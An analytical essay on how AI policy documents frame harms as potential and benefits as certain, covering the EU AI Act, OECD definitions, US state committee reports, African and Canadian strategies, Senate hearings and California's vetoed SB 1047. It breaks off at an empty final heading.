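# How framing AI risks as potential rather than actual affects policy and advocacy

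## What "potential" and "actual" mean when applied to AI harm

Most documents that governments, companies and international organisations publish on managing artificial intelligence (AI) discuss both its benefits and its harms. They often state the benefits as fact and the harms as possibilities, as in "AI improves patient care, but it may discriminate against some patients." The reverse would be "AI discriminates against some patients, but it may improve patient care." If a hospital system does both, neither sentence is false. But a health minister who reads only the first will probably buy the system and have someone monitor it, while one who reads only the second will probably want the discrimination fixed first.

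Milder contrasts of this kind occur in law. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, begins with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain its purpose. Recital 4 states that AI "contributes to a wide array of economic, environmental and societal benefits", while recital 5 states that it "may generate risks and cause harm" to public interests and to fundamental rights, the EU's term for the human rights that its Charter protects. This contrast is easy to overstate. The legislators tied "may" to circumstances, since a law that covers every AI system can hardly assert that every one does damage. They also wrote "can" about several of the benefits, and in recital 1 they referred without qualification to "the harmful effects of AI systems". Still, the benefits depend on circumstances as much as the harms do, and the legislators opened only the recital on harms with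 that caveat.

### Framing

Choosing between such sentences is an act of framing, which the communication scholar Robert Entman described in *Framing* (1993) as selecting some aspects of a matter and stressing them. He listed four functions of a frame, which are to define a problem, name a cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. In his example, American news reports on foreign affairs during the cold war presented certain civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy. The first hospital sentence presents the problem as how to benefit safely from a working technology, so monitoring looks like the remedy. The second presents the problem as discrimination already under way, which calls for repair or withdrawal.

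To show how much wording can matter, Entman retold an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people (72%) chose the certain option. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same programmes by the number of deaths, as either 400 for certain or a two-thirds chance of 600, only 22% chose the certain option.

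That result does not apply to every text. Entman warned that a frame in a text may not influence readers, who bring their own beliefs. The word "may" in a policy document therefore does not prove that the wording changed the policy. Showing that requires evidence about what officials and campaigners did next. Entman uses "salience" to mean how prominent a piece of information is to an audience, while public opinion research usually uses it to mean how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important. The second meaning is the one that matters for disputes about AI priorities.

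### Risk, incident, hazard and impact

A harm is an injury or loss, including a violation of rights, that has happened to people, groups or the environment. A risk is a forecast of harm, and *Article 3* of the AI Act defines it as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the example of a chemical plant, where an explosion is a greater risk if many people live nearby because it would harm more people.

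The AI Act sets stricter rules for applications with a higher estimated risk, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Risk levels*. Lawyers call this risk-based regulation, in contrast to rights-based regulation, which starts from what people are entitled to. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes the resulting controls as *ex ante*, meaning that they apply before any harm occurs. The provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must anticipate and guard against foreseeable misuse.

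A second duty, reporting, applies only after harm has occurred, so a near miss does not trigger it. The Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that spreads across several member states.

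The Act sometimes uses "risk" to include harm that has already happened. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. For the most capable of these models, the rules cover systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to such models. *Article 3* ties systemic risk to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, rights or society.

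The clearest distinction between actual and potential AI harm comes from definitions by Perset and Aranda, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body for economic policy. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "could plausibly lead" to an incident. The two definitions list practically the same harms. They are not binding. Perset and Aranda meant them as common terms for monitoring, and left each country to decide which incidents and hazards to address.

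Researchers disagree about whether near misses are hazards or incidents. Perset and Aranda count them as hazards, while *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them in its working definition of incidents and notes that the field had reached no consensus by July 2025. A delivery robot that stops just short of a child would be an incident under the second definition but not the first, so totals from different databases are hard to compare. The meaning of "harm" also varies. Perset and Aranda use it for both potential and actual harm, so a list of "AI harms" that follows their usage may include things that have never happened.

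The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a standard of conduct for companies that the United Nations adopted in 2011, give the clearest statement of the duty to remedy harm, the duty that matters most to people already harmed. Under the Principles, a company should prevent or mitigate potential impacts on human rights, which may occur, and remedy actual impacts, which have already occurred. The commentary to Principle 17 also equates "human rights risks" with *potential* impacts. Under these definitions, calling an existing violation a "risk" moves it from the category that requires remedy to the one that requires prevention. The Principles are separate from legal liability, so the mislabeling does not by itself change a company's legal position, but it does change what critics can ask of the company under a standard it may have publicly accepted.

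### One system, two true descriptions

A hypothetical case shows why people can honestly disagree about whether a harm is "potential" or "actual". A welfare office uses an AI system to check 100,000 benefit claims for fraud. The system wrongly flags 2% of the claimants, and a flag stops the payment until an official has checked the claim.

Each claimant has a 2% chance of being harmed. Across 100,000 claimants, that means about 2,000 people without money they were owed. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(100,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 44, so the count will almost certainly be between 1,870 and 2,130. The probability that the system harms nobody is 0.98^100,000, which is effectively zero. "You may lose your payment" is therefore accurate in a letter to one claimant, but "The system may harm some claimants" understates a near certainty in a report to parliament.

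Officials tend to choose different policies depending on whether they think of the harm as a chance or a count. An official who thinks of a 2% chance will ask whether it is tolerable, whether better data could reduce it to 1%, and whether the letters explain how to appeal. Thinking of 2,000 people is more likely to lead to a budget for staff to review their cases, back payments and compensation, and to somebody being held responsible for accepting that number. But the count can also mislead, because it leaves out the 98,000 people the system did not wrongly flag and what would have happened without the system. If human checkers used to stop 3% of payments by mistake, the system means 1,000 fewer people have their payments wrongly stopped.

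Both figures can also hide who bears the loss. Suppose that 10,000 of the claimants live in certain neighbourhoods and the system wrongly flags 11% of them, against 1% of the other 90,000. That is 1,100 people in those neighbourhoods and 900 elsewhere. The total is still 2,000 and the average is still 2%, but hardly any claimant's own risk is 2%.

Before the system runs, the expected wrong flags are a risk under the AI Act, a hazard for the OECD and a potential impact under the Guiding Principles. Once the payments stop, the event is an incident under the OECD's definition, which covers financial loss. Under the Guiding Principles, it is now an actual impact that the system's supplier should help put right. It is less clear whether the EU's reporting duty applies. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a breach of fundamental rights as reportable only if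 it interferes with them significantly and on a large scale. The 1,100 come close to one of its examples, a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. Scattered errors with no such pattern might not qualify, even though each person's loss is the same.

The claimants may also never learn why their money stopped. Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, argues that human rights bodies, which work through complaints by individual victims, are largely ineffective against many effects of AI because those effects are so dispersed and opaque. People may notice such harms only as an aggregate count.

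### Three separate complaints

Critics of AI policy documents tend to run together three complaints that need different evidence.

One problem is that officials describe documented harm as merely possible. Whether a harm has occurred is a question of fact. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) cites wrongful arrests after errors by facial recognition software. A ministry that writes that such software "could lead to wrongful arrests" leaves out that it already has. The taxonomy draws on a public repository of more than 1,500 incidents and issues. It classes a harm as actual if published sources explicitly state that it occurred, and as potential if they suggest that it is reasonably likely. This rule is workable, but it counts a harm as actual only if somebody has reported it, and Abercrombie and colleagues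 note that developers have little incentive to report harms. They also maintain that researchers have studied near-term harms much less than industry and government have studied benefits and risks, which is plausible, though they offer no count to support it.

A different complaint is that authors state benefits with more certainty than harms. Testing this requires comparing how a text words each, and the imbalance can exist even where no harm has yet occurred. For example, "This tutoring program will raise exam results and may mislead some pupils" contains two forecasts about a program that no school has tried, but only the harm is worded as uncertain. The remedy is to apply the same standard of evidence to both claims, which might mean weakening the "will" as easily as strengthening the "may".

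The last complaint is that governments or funders put future catastrophes ahead of present harms. These catastrophes are often existential risks, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Someone can rank these risks first, because they think extinction would be incomparably worse, and still describe present harms frankly in the past tense. A company that sells fraud-detection software can also play down the harm to claimants it wrongly flagged without considering extinction at all. Civil society organisations, the non-governmental, non-profit groups that campaign, research or litigate in what they see as the public interest, often respond to talk of catastrophe with the distraction argument, the claim that it takes attention or resources from present harms. This is a causal claim, which reading policy documents cannot settle.

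### When "potential" is the accurate word

There is no harm to report from a system that nobody has used. Under the UN's Principle 18, companies should assess human rights impacts before a new activity begins, when every impact is by definition potential. Abercrombie and colleagues argue strongly for attention to real harms, but they concede that the harms of new technologies such as generative AI are still unclear. Once the welfare office has run its system for a year, however, "potential" still applies to future errors but not to those the system has already made.

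Rare catastrophes are harder to assess because we have so little experience of them. A hypothetical failure with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of injuring two million people has an expected toll of 2,000 people a year, the same as the benefit system's if the office screens 100,000 claims annually. Over ten years, the benefit system would harm some 20,000 people, while there is about a 99% chance (0.999^10) that the catastrophe would not happen. A regulator who acts only on actual harm would have ample grounds to act against the benefit system but, most probably, none to act against the other until the catastrophe happened. The legal definition of risk is partly meant to cover such cases.

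Sometimes a harm has clearly occurred but its cause is disputed. For example, a bank may refuse a loan after an AI system rates the applicant unreliable, when a human clerk might have refused it too. The careful wording is then "AI may have caused this" rather than "AI may cause this", because the applicant has already been refused. The European Commission proposes a counterfactual test, under which a malfunction is a cause if the harm would not have occurred in the same form without it. The Commission also accepts indirect causes, such as a wrong analysis of a medical scan that leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. Under *Article 73*, providers must report an incident once a causal link is reasonably likely, or as soon as they suspect one if a person has died.

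## How US state reports and national strategies weigh benefits against risks

It is hard to judge from one document whether governments word the benefits of AI more firmly than its harms, because the answer can depend on which document is chosen. Comparing many documents of the same kind is a fairer test, and US states have produced some. Without a comprehensive federal law on AI, governors and legislatures set up committees to study the technology and advise on policy. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, searched all 50 states, found such committees in 31, and analysed the reports of the 18 that had published one. The reports are five to 100 pages long. Vermont's dates from 2020 and most of the others from 2023 and 2024.

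### How deeply the committees discussed each side

The researchers scored the reports in nine areas: government services, workforce and economy, health, education, climate, transportation, public safety, entertainment and marketing, and agriculture. In each area, every report received one score for its discussion of benefits and another for its discussion of risks. The score was zero if the committee did not mention them, one if it mentioned them in passing, and two if it discussed them substantively, such as in a whole section or with a definition, several examples or recommendations. To avoid penalising short reports, the researchers also gave a two wherever a topic had clearly been a key consideration.

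Each area can score up to two points per report for benefits and two for risks, so the maximum across the 18 reports is 36 for each. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. In agriculture, committees wrote about precision farming and better crop yields, but none mentioned a risk.

These totals don't show how the points were distributed among the committees. The 21 points for risks in government services could mean that three committees discussed them in depth and the other 15 mentioned them briefly, or that ten discussed them in depth, one mentioned them briefly and seven ignored them. A reader worried about committees ignoring risks would find the second case much worse.

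To check whether the gap could be due to chance, Migineishvili's team used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired scores (say, Georgia's scores for the benefits and the risks of AI in health). The test drops ties, ranks the remaining differences by size, and adds up the ranks separately for pairs that favour benefits and pairs that favour risks. If committees had no leaning, the two sums would be about equal. The test gave a statistic of 330 and a p-value below 0.0001, so sums this unequal would be very unlikely if committees had no leaning.

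Pairs from the same state are not independent, though, since a committee that discusses benefits at length in one area will probably do so in every area. The leaning toward benefits remained in regressions that allowed for differences between states and between areas. With each extra point of depth, the odds that a score belonged to a benefit rather than a risk rose by about 68% (95% confidence interval 35% to 111%).

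The gap may come partly from how the committees arranged their reports. They tended to list benefits area by area but describe risks in general terms, such as bias, misinformation or overreliance on AI. A report could therefore discuss algorithmic bias at length and still be counted as naming no health risks because it never mentioned hospitals. Layout does not fully explain the gap on climate, however. Committees often praised AI as a help with climate goals, but only about three of the 18 mentioned any environmental harm from AI, even though the electricity that large models consume is as specific to climate policy as a better-run power grid. Migineishvili and colleagues also found much of the discussion of risk cursory, with terms such as "high-risk" and "misuse" left undefined.

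The committees had reasons to look for benefits. Eleven of the 18 gave economic growth as a purpose, and ten gave better government operations. Those purposes only partly justify a focus on benefits, because 15 of the 18 also gave responsible governance as a purpose, which means most had set out to weigh both benefits and risks.

The committees' choice of advisers may also have influenced their reports. New Jersey's committee consulted 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry, 11 from academia and three from civic groups. A software company can describe in detail what its product does for a city, while few committees hear from somebody whose benefits stopped because of an error. However, Migineishvili's team did not test whether committees with more industry advisers wrote more one-sided reports.

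### Depth is not certainty

The researchers' scores show that committees wrote more about benefits than about risks, but not that they treated benefits as certain and harms as merely possible. A committee that discussed a risk for ten pages and called all of it hypothetical would score two, while one that stated in a single sentence that a system had already harmed people would score one. The benefit scores have the same problem, since the researchers counted examples of AI's *potential* to help with a task.

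No published study appears to have counted verb tenses or modal verbs, such as "may" and "will", in AI policy documents. A good study would record how firmly officials worded each claim and compare that wording with the evidence available at the time.

Two passages from New Jersey's 2024 report can illustrate what such a study would look for. Migineishvili's team quoted both with light edits. The passages were chosen for their contrast, so they are not evidence about the rest of that report or the other 17.

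In one passage, the committee recommends an ethical framework that would protect students' data and promote an understanding of "potential biases and inaccuracies in AI outputs". It calls these harms only "potential" and doesn't say there that AI systems do produce biased or inaccurate answers, although by 2024 anyone who had used a chatbot for long had seen it make mistakes. The wording is defensible for a teacher looking at a single answer, but it understates the risk for a state government deciding on a whole school system, where some biased or inaccurate answers are nearly certain.

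The other passage argues against waiting until people understand generative AI better. The committee attributes the case for waiting to what "some may believe", then replies that "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay" and that expanding adoption "will become" harder the longer the state takes. The committee states this forecast without hedging, but it is debatable, since late adopters of a technology often get cheaper products and can learn from other people's mistakes.

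The committee presented the losses from delay as certain, which is not quite the same as presenting a benefit of AI as certain. The difference affects policy because certain and growing losses are a reason to buy the system this year, while a potential bias is a reason for training and vigilance.

### Catastrophic risks

The state reports barely mentioned catastrophe, so the distraction argument can hardly explain how they treated present harms. Migineishvili's team compared the reports with the AI Risk Repository, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology catalogue whose March 2025 version drew more than 700 risks from 65 research documents. For each type of risk, the team compared the share of research documents that mention it with the share of state reports that do, however briefly.

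| Type of risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 33% | 50% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
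| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |

No committee discussed AI that pursues its own goals. If committees had raised that risk as often as researchers do, eight or nine of the 18 reports would have mentioned it. Only two or three reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm (the study gives the share as 16% in one place and 13% in another).

Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is biased. The documents in the repository exist to catalogue risks and the state reports do not, so lower figures for the states are expected. But this bias should lower the states' figures for every risk. The committees matched the researchers on discrimination and exceeded them on unequal performance and transparency, so their omission of catastrophic risks was selective. One charitable guess is that they left weapons and runaway systems to the federal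 government and kept to matters that states already handle, such as hiring, schools and policing.

The reports therefore fit poorly with either side's case in the dispute over which AI risks to prioritize. Committees covered present harms in less depth than benefits, even though they hardly mentioned catastrophes. Talk of extinction may still draw attention away from present harms in a legislature or a newsroom, but in these reports the attention went to benefits such as chatbots for public services and earlier diagnosis of disease. People who worry most about catastrophe have at least as much reason to complain about these reports as people who worry about bias.

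The imbalance's effect on policy is harder to tell. Several committees recommended little beyond further study. Vermont's advised against new state regulations of AI for the time being, and Connecticut's wanted a permanent advisory committee. Texas's, by contrast, proposed mandatory risk assessments for high-risk systems in both government and business. Migineishvili's team also cite research by Srinivas Parinandi and colleagues, who found in 2024 that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. States that already wanted to regulate may have been quicker to form committees, but the correlation is still some evidence against the idea that a report that emphasizes benefits reliably prevents regulation.

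### AI as inevitable

Many committees took the spread of AI for granted. The Massachusetts committee declared "a real inflection point", and Vermont's committee urged immediate investment to stay at the forefront of a technological revolution. According to Migineishvili and colleagues, the option of slowing or refusing adoption was largely absent. A committee that takes adoption for granted considers only how to manage the risks.

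*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) summarises a 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, published before the release of ChatGPT. The four governments had different political and economic visions, but all presented AI as an inevitable and disruptive force. They then cited the uncertainty about its future as a reason for the state to lead.

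Bareis and Katzenbach also proposed that such language can affect policy through what they called "lock-in". Once a government has invested in a promised future, it needs a return on the money, and the public expects it to keep the promise. On this account, the wording matters more for committing the government that wrote it than for persuading readers. The idea is sensible, but a study of texts cannot establish it, because countries that saw each other as rivals might have spent the same money whatever their strategies said.

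Claiming that AI's spread is inevitable is different from claiming that its benefits are certain. Oldenburg and Papyshev find the first claim among people who warn that AI could end humanity, and they see a related fatalism in some critics of present harms, who think those harms are too deeply rooted for regulation to fix. Some early forecasts of widespread use have come true, but that does not prove that AI's spread was unavoidable, let alone that any particular hospital or school has to buy it.

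More recently, Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 African countries and the African Union and rated how strongly each stressed development and how prominent it made safety. They rated all 14 "high" on development. On safety, they rated Nigeria and Morocco "high"; Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda and the African Union "medium-high"; South Africa "medium"; and Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania "low".

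A strategy can evidently promote AI and still address its risks when a government wants it to. Nigeria's strategy links AI to the government's ambition of a trillion-dollar economy and also includes a formal framework for assessing risks. This variation bears on the most common defence of one-sided strategies, which is that a strategy exists to promote adoption and that officials deal with risk elsewhere. The defence describes the genre fairly, but it doesn't show that a strategy has to leave risk out.

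African governments did not reliably give safety more prominence in their public statements than in their strategies. Iluobe and Selvan also rated 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026. They had both strategies and public statements for nine countries and the African Union. Four of those ten gave safety less prominence in their statements, with Ethiopia falling from "medium-high" to "low". Five kept the same rating, and only South Africa's rose. People who heard only the statements would often have got a rosier picture than the strategies gave. However, the ratings are two readers' judgements, and the collection leaves out some statements because they lacked translations.

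Where African governments did discuss safety, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little about the concentration of power or about advanced systems with goals that conflict with human welfare. This pattern resembles the one in the American states, but it has exceptions. Kenya's strategy, for example, discusses the power of technology platforms, which is close to the concern about concentrated power that Iluobe and Selvan found mostly missing.

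Iluobe and Selvan consider the sympathetic explanation that a government short of clinics and electricity will treat safety as a luxury that can wait. They reply that many of the harms have already occurred. In Kenya's 2022 elections, for example, altered audio clips and social media bots helped to inflame ethnic tensions. They also point out that such harms have identifiable victims and fit the work of existing regulators, which would explain why governments notice them before more diffuse ones. Both points are persuasive. Iluobe and Selvan go further and call the trade-off between innovation and safety "largely artificial", but ratings of policy documents cannot show this, and a ministry with six qualified engineers does have to decide what they work on.

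### Canada's strategy of June 2026

The wording of a single strategy can be more mixed than these ratings suggest. When Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, announced the national strategy "AI for All" on 4 June 2026, he said, "The question isn't whether AI will transform our lives. It will" (Kuijper Dickson, *Trust AI, they say*, 2026). The central claim of *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) is that adoption will bring the benefits, and its main target is to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034.

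The document did, however, state some harms as fact and hedge several benefits. It stated that "the risks of AI are real" and that deepfakes, fabricated but realistic images and recordings, are "already used as a form of sexual violence", particularly against women and children. It also acknowledged considerable evidence that AI harms fall disproportionately on Indigenous peoples and other disadvantaged groups. Among the benefits, a Halifax cardiologist's tool for diagnosing heart murmurs in newborns "could" shorten waits to see a specialist, and a method for detecting cancer "has the potential" to spare patients further surgery. But the document also stated that algorithmic biases "can" cause harm, which is weaker wording than its own remarks about disadvantaged groups support.

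Some of the softening happened after publication. The Canadian Press' *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026), a news agency's summary from launch day, said the government promised to protect workers and children from "potential harms". The corresponding promise in the strategy is to protect Canadians from "the risks and harms of AI". Many more people will have read the news than the 50-page strategy.

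The government was least careful with its economic forecasts. Early in the strategy, it promises to help create "up to" 250,000 jobs through AI adoption by 2031. About ten pages later, it projects that, with the right actions, "over" 250,000 AI-relevant jobs will be created by the same year. It mentions that entry-level roles are shrinking but doesn't estimate how many jobs AI will eliminate, so readers can't tell whether to expect a net gain.

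The commitments show a larger imbalance. The government set dates for business adoption, the new jobs and a national supercomputer. It even set the 2026 budget as the date for exploring ways to encourage investors to reinvest their gains in AI startups. It also promised a new consumer privacy law and online safety laws, but gave no date for either. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI models, is to receive $50 million, while two programmes to help businesses adopt AI are worth $500 million each. In *Canada’s AI strategy reads like old news*, the political scientist Wendy Wong estimates that about $2.1 billion of the strategy's $2.3 billion goes to goals other than protecting and empowering Canadians.

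Spending is a poor measure of protection because a privacy law costs a government little but can bind every company in the country. The missing dates are therefore more informative than the budget. In The Walrus' *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026), the policy analyst Vass Bednar recalls that two earlier privacy bills died in Parliament. The second contained an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have placed legal duties on AI companies.

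The Canadian government defends its strategy partly by saying that it prefers several specific laws to a single general one. *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, describes this approach as targeted regulation of discrete risks, supported by wider digital reforms. On this view, detailed rules never belonged in the strategy. The government also argues that slow adoption is itself a problem. Only about 8% of small and medium-sized Canadian firms use AI, compared with 26% in Germany, and Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries in an international survey of trust in AI. Officials concluded that low AI literacy and low trust were holding the country back.

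Slow adoption can also cause deaths. At St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, CHARTWatch monitors patients and warns staff when one is about to deteriorate. The strategy cites a study in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*, which found that unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26% after the hospital began using the system. Because the study compared deaths before and after the change, it can't rule out every other cause. But if most of the effect is real, hospitals that wait for perfect evidence are losing patients they could have saved, and nobody will record those deaths as harms of delay.

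The government and its critics also disagree about what distrust means. The government treats it as an obstacle to adoption that free training and better safeguards can remove. Alissa Centivany and her co-authors, also writing in The Walrus, object that this makes public trust a means to an end. They point to a chatbot that Canada's tax agency withdrew because, by their account, 67% of its answers were wrong. The government does not mention this in its plans for AI in public services. If people distrust AI because of failures like this one, a course on how AI works will not reassure them and may deepen their distrust. Danica Pawlick-Potts, a researcher who supports AI literacy, argues in the same collection that people who understand the technology should also be free to refuse it.

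Other contributors focused on the law. Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist, described the planned safeguards as largely voluntary and noted that the government had not committed to legislate for any type of high-risk system. Cynthia Khoo, a human rights lawyer, observed that the term "human rights" never appears in the strategy. She is right, though the strategy does refer to a fundamental right to privacy and to the rights of citizens. The magazine chose whom to ask, so its headline does not show what experts in general think. Several contributors also offered praise, including for the government's diagnosis of where Canada stands.

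This opposition shouldn't be attributed to the strategy's wording. Fenwick McKelvey, another contributor, had already taken part in a national consultation on AI that civil society groups organised in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act had also failed before the strategy appeared, so the decision not to revive a general AI law may have shaped the strategy's language rather than followed from it.

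Not all critics wanted officials to focus on actual harms instead of potential ones. In *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* (2026), NUPGE, a union federation that represents public employees, relied heavily on harms that had not yet happened. It warned that data centres could send utility prices soaring and that unforeseen problems could emerge. It treated this uncertainty as a reason to demand laws immediately, "not after serious damage has been done".

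The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank, reverses the usual contrast in its guide *Think twice* (Mertins-Kirkwood and Pettigrew, 2026). The guide states the harms of the AI industry as fact and calls the benefits of adoption "speculative". That word fits the government's forecast of 250,000 jobs, but not the fall in deaths at St. Michael's, which researchers have already measured.

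## US Senate hearings and the defeat of California's SB 1047

The committees that advised US states hardly mentioned AI catastrophes, but legislators in Washington and Sacramento debated them at length in 2023 and 2024. Opponents of regulation called these catastrophes hypothetical, but few people said the same of AI's promised benefits, many of which were just as far off.

### The Senate's hearings on AI

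*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in those two years. The senators heard 21 witnesses over about 15 hours, on subjects from general principles of regulation to journalism and election deepfakes. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped short passages of testimony by theme to find beliefs about AI that witnesses and senators shared. Three stood out: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its spread is inevitable, and that American companies advance the nation's values by building it.

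The testimony on benefits shows how a caveat can be dropped. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the senators that the company was working on tools that might one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but said, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had signed a call to pause the training of more powerful systems, told the senators that AI with general human-level abilities could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach calculates that this is about 222 times the value of the US stock market.

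Leach concludes that such promises sidelined harms already occurring, such as discrimination and environmental damage, by implying that future benefits would vastly outweigh them. The quotations support only part of this. Leach looked for beliefs that favour the industry and did not count how often they came up, so they may have been less dominant than the study suggests. Blumenthal introduced the list of uses by saying "we haven't really talked about them much", so the benefits can hardly have dominated that hearing. Another senator, Dick Durbin, did hedge, referring to AI's "positive potential". Leach also describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but the study lists only eight of the 21 as solely from that industry, and another five had present or past ties to it.

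Still, Altman's cure for cancer was also hypothetical by the standard that opponents of regulation in California later applied to catastrophes. At the hearings, Christina Montgomery of IBM urged Congress to adopt "precision regulation", meaning rules for specific uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. This argument also reappeared in California.

### What SB 1047 would have required

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered only AI models costing more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to write protocols for preventing catastrophes, submit their safety plans to the state attorney general, and be able to turn off models under their direct control. The attorney general could have held them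 liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. *California Governor Signs AI Governance Measures into Law* (2024), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, adds that developers would have had to determine that a model could not create an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a catastrophe.

How heavy these duties were is debatable. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summed up most of them as having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. But a developer that must rule out an unreasonable risk may also have to hold back a model it can't show to be safe enough.

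Fortune (2024) reported that the bill's supporters worried about threats to critical infrastructure and the creation of nuclear weapons. They included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most prominent AI researchers. Bengio called the bill "a positive and reasonable step". The bill did not deal with discrimination, deepfakes or lost jobs, which other bills covered.

### "Hypothetical" and "demonstrable" risks

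On 7 August 2024, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Wiener urging him to put the bill aside (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She made a version of the distraction argument, objecting that the bill concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" and paid little attention to "demonstrable AI risks" such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes.

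The word "hypothetical" combined two claims. It meant that AI had not yet caused such a catastrophe, which was true, and that there was little reason to expect one, which depends on evidence about what models can do. Lofgren wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties, and cited a paper on openly available models. But a laboratory test showing that a model can help someone make a pathogen is evidence of a hazard, in the OECD's sense, even if nobody has made one.

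"Existential" was also a poor description, because a cyberattack that shuts down an electric grid could kill many people without threatening humanity's survival. Wiener objected to the word for this reason, and argued that AI companies themselves acknowledged the dangers. He told KQED, a Californian broadcaster, that the bill only required safety tests that the companies had "repeatedly and publicly committed to perform".

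Lofgren's allies did not agree on which harms were demonstrable. Ro Khanna, another Californian Democrat, also opposed the bill. Opportunity Now San Jose's *Silicon Valley Reps* reproduces a statement in which he supported regulation to address "potential risks including misinformation, deepfakes, and an increase in wealth disparity". Two of these three were on Lofgren's list of demonstrable risks. Politicians evidently used "potential" out of habit as well as for tactical reasons, since Khanna had nothing to gain here from making deepfakes sound unreal.

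Lofgren also predicted harms from the bill, and worded several of these predictions more firmly than its supporters worded their warnings. She wrote that developers' natural response "will be to stop releasing open-source models", which other people can download and adapt, and that shutdown requirements "would decimate" the businesses built around AI models. As evidence that companies might avoid California, she cited Meta's decision not to release some advanced models in Europe. This single example gave her some support, but the harms she predicted had not happened, and neither had the catastrophes that the bill's supporters warned about.

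Lofgren's best objection was that the science of AI safety was immature and developers had no standardised tests to confirm whether a model could cause critical harm. She weakened this point by writing that companies would have to follow federal guidance that did not yet exist. According to a rebuttal in the magazine The Nation (2024), the bill only required developers to "consider" such guidance, and the federal standards agency had begun to supply it. But guidance does not create a reliable test, and without one, a company could face liability for a judgement that nobody knew how to make well.

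### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", disagreed with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve, and never described the harms the bill was meant to prevent as hypothetical.

His main objection was to regulating models by their size. Smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". This objection was itself a forecast about dangers that "may emerge". He also argued that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. The first objection is a reason to regulate more models, whereas the second, which resembles IBM's case for precision regulation, is a reason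 to regulate fewer uses.

Newsom wanted any Californian approach to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and praised federal work on guidance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Lofgren had used the same eight words in her August letter, which suggests that the letter, or some common source, influenced how Newsom explained the veto. But Newsom applied the phrase to national security risks, which include the kinds of attack that Lofgren had called hypothetical. A government can demonstrate such a risk by testing models before an attack occurs.

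### Bills on harms that were already occurring

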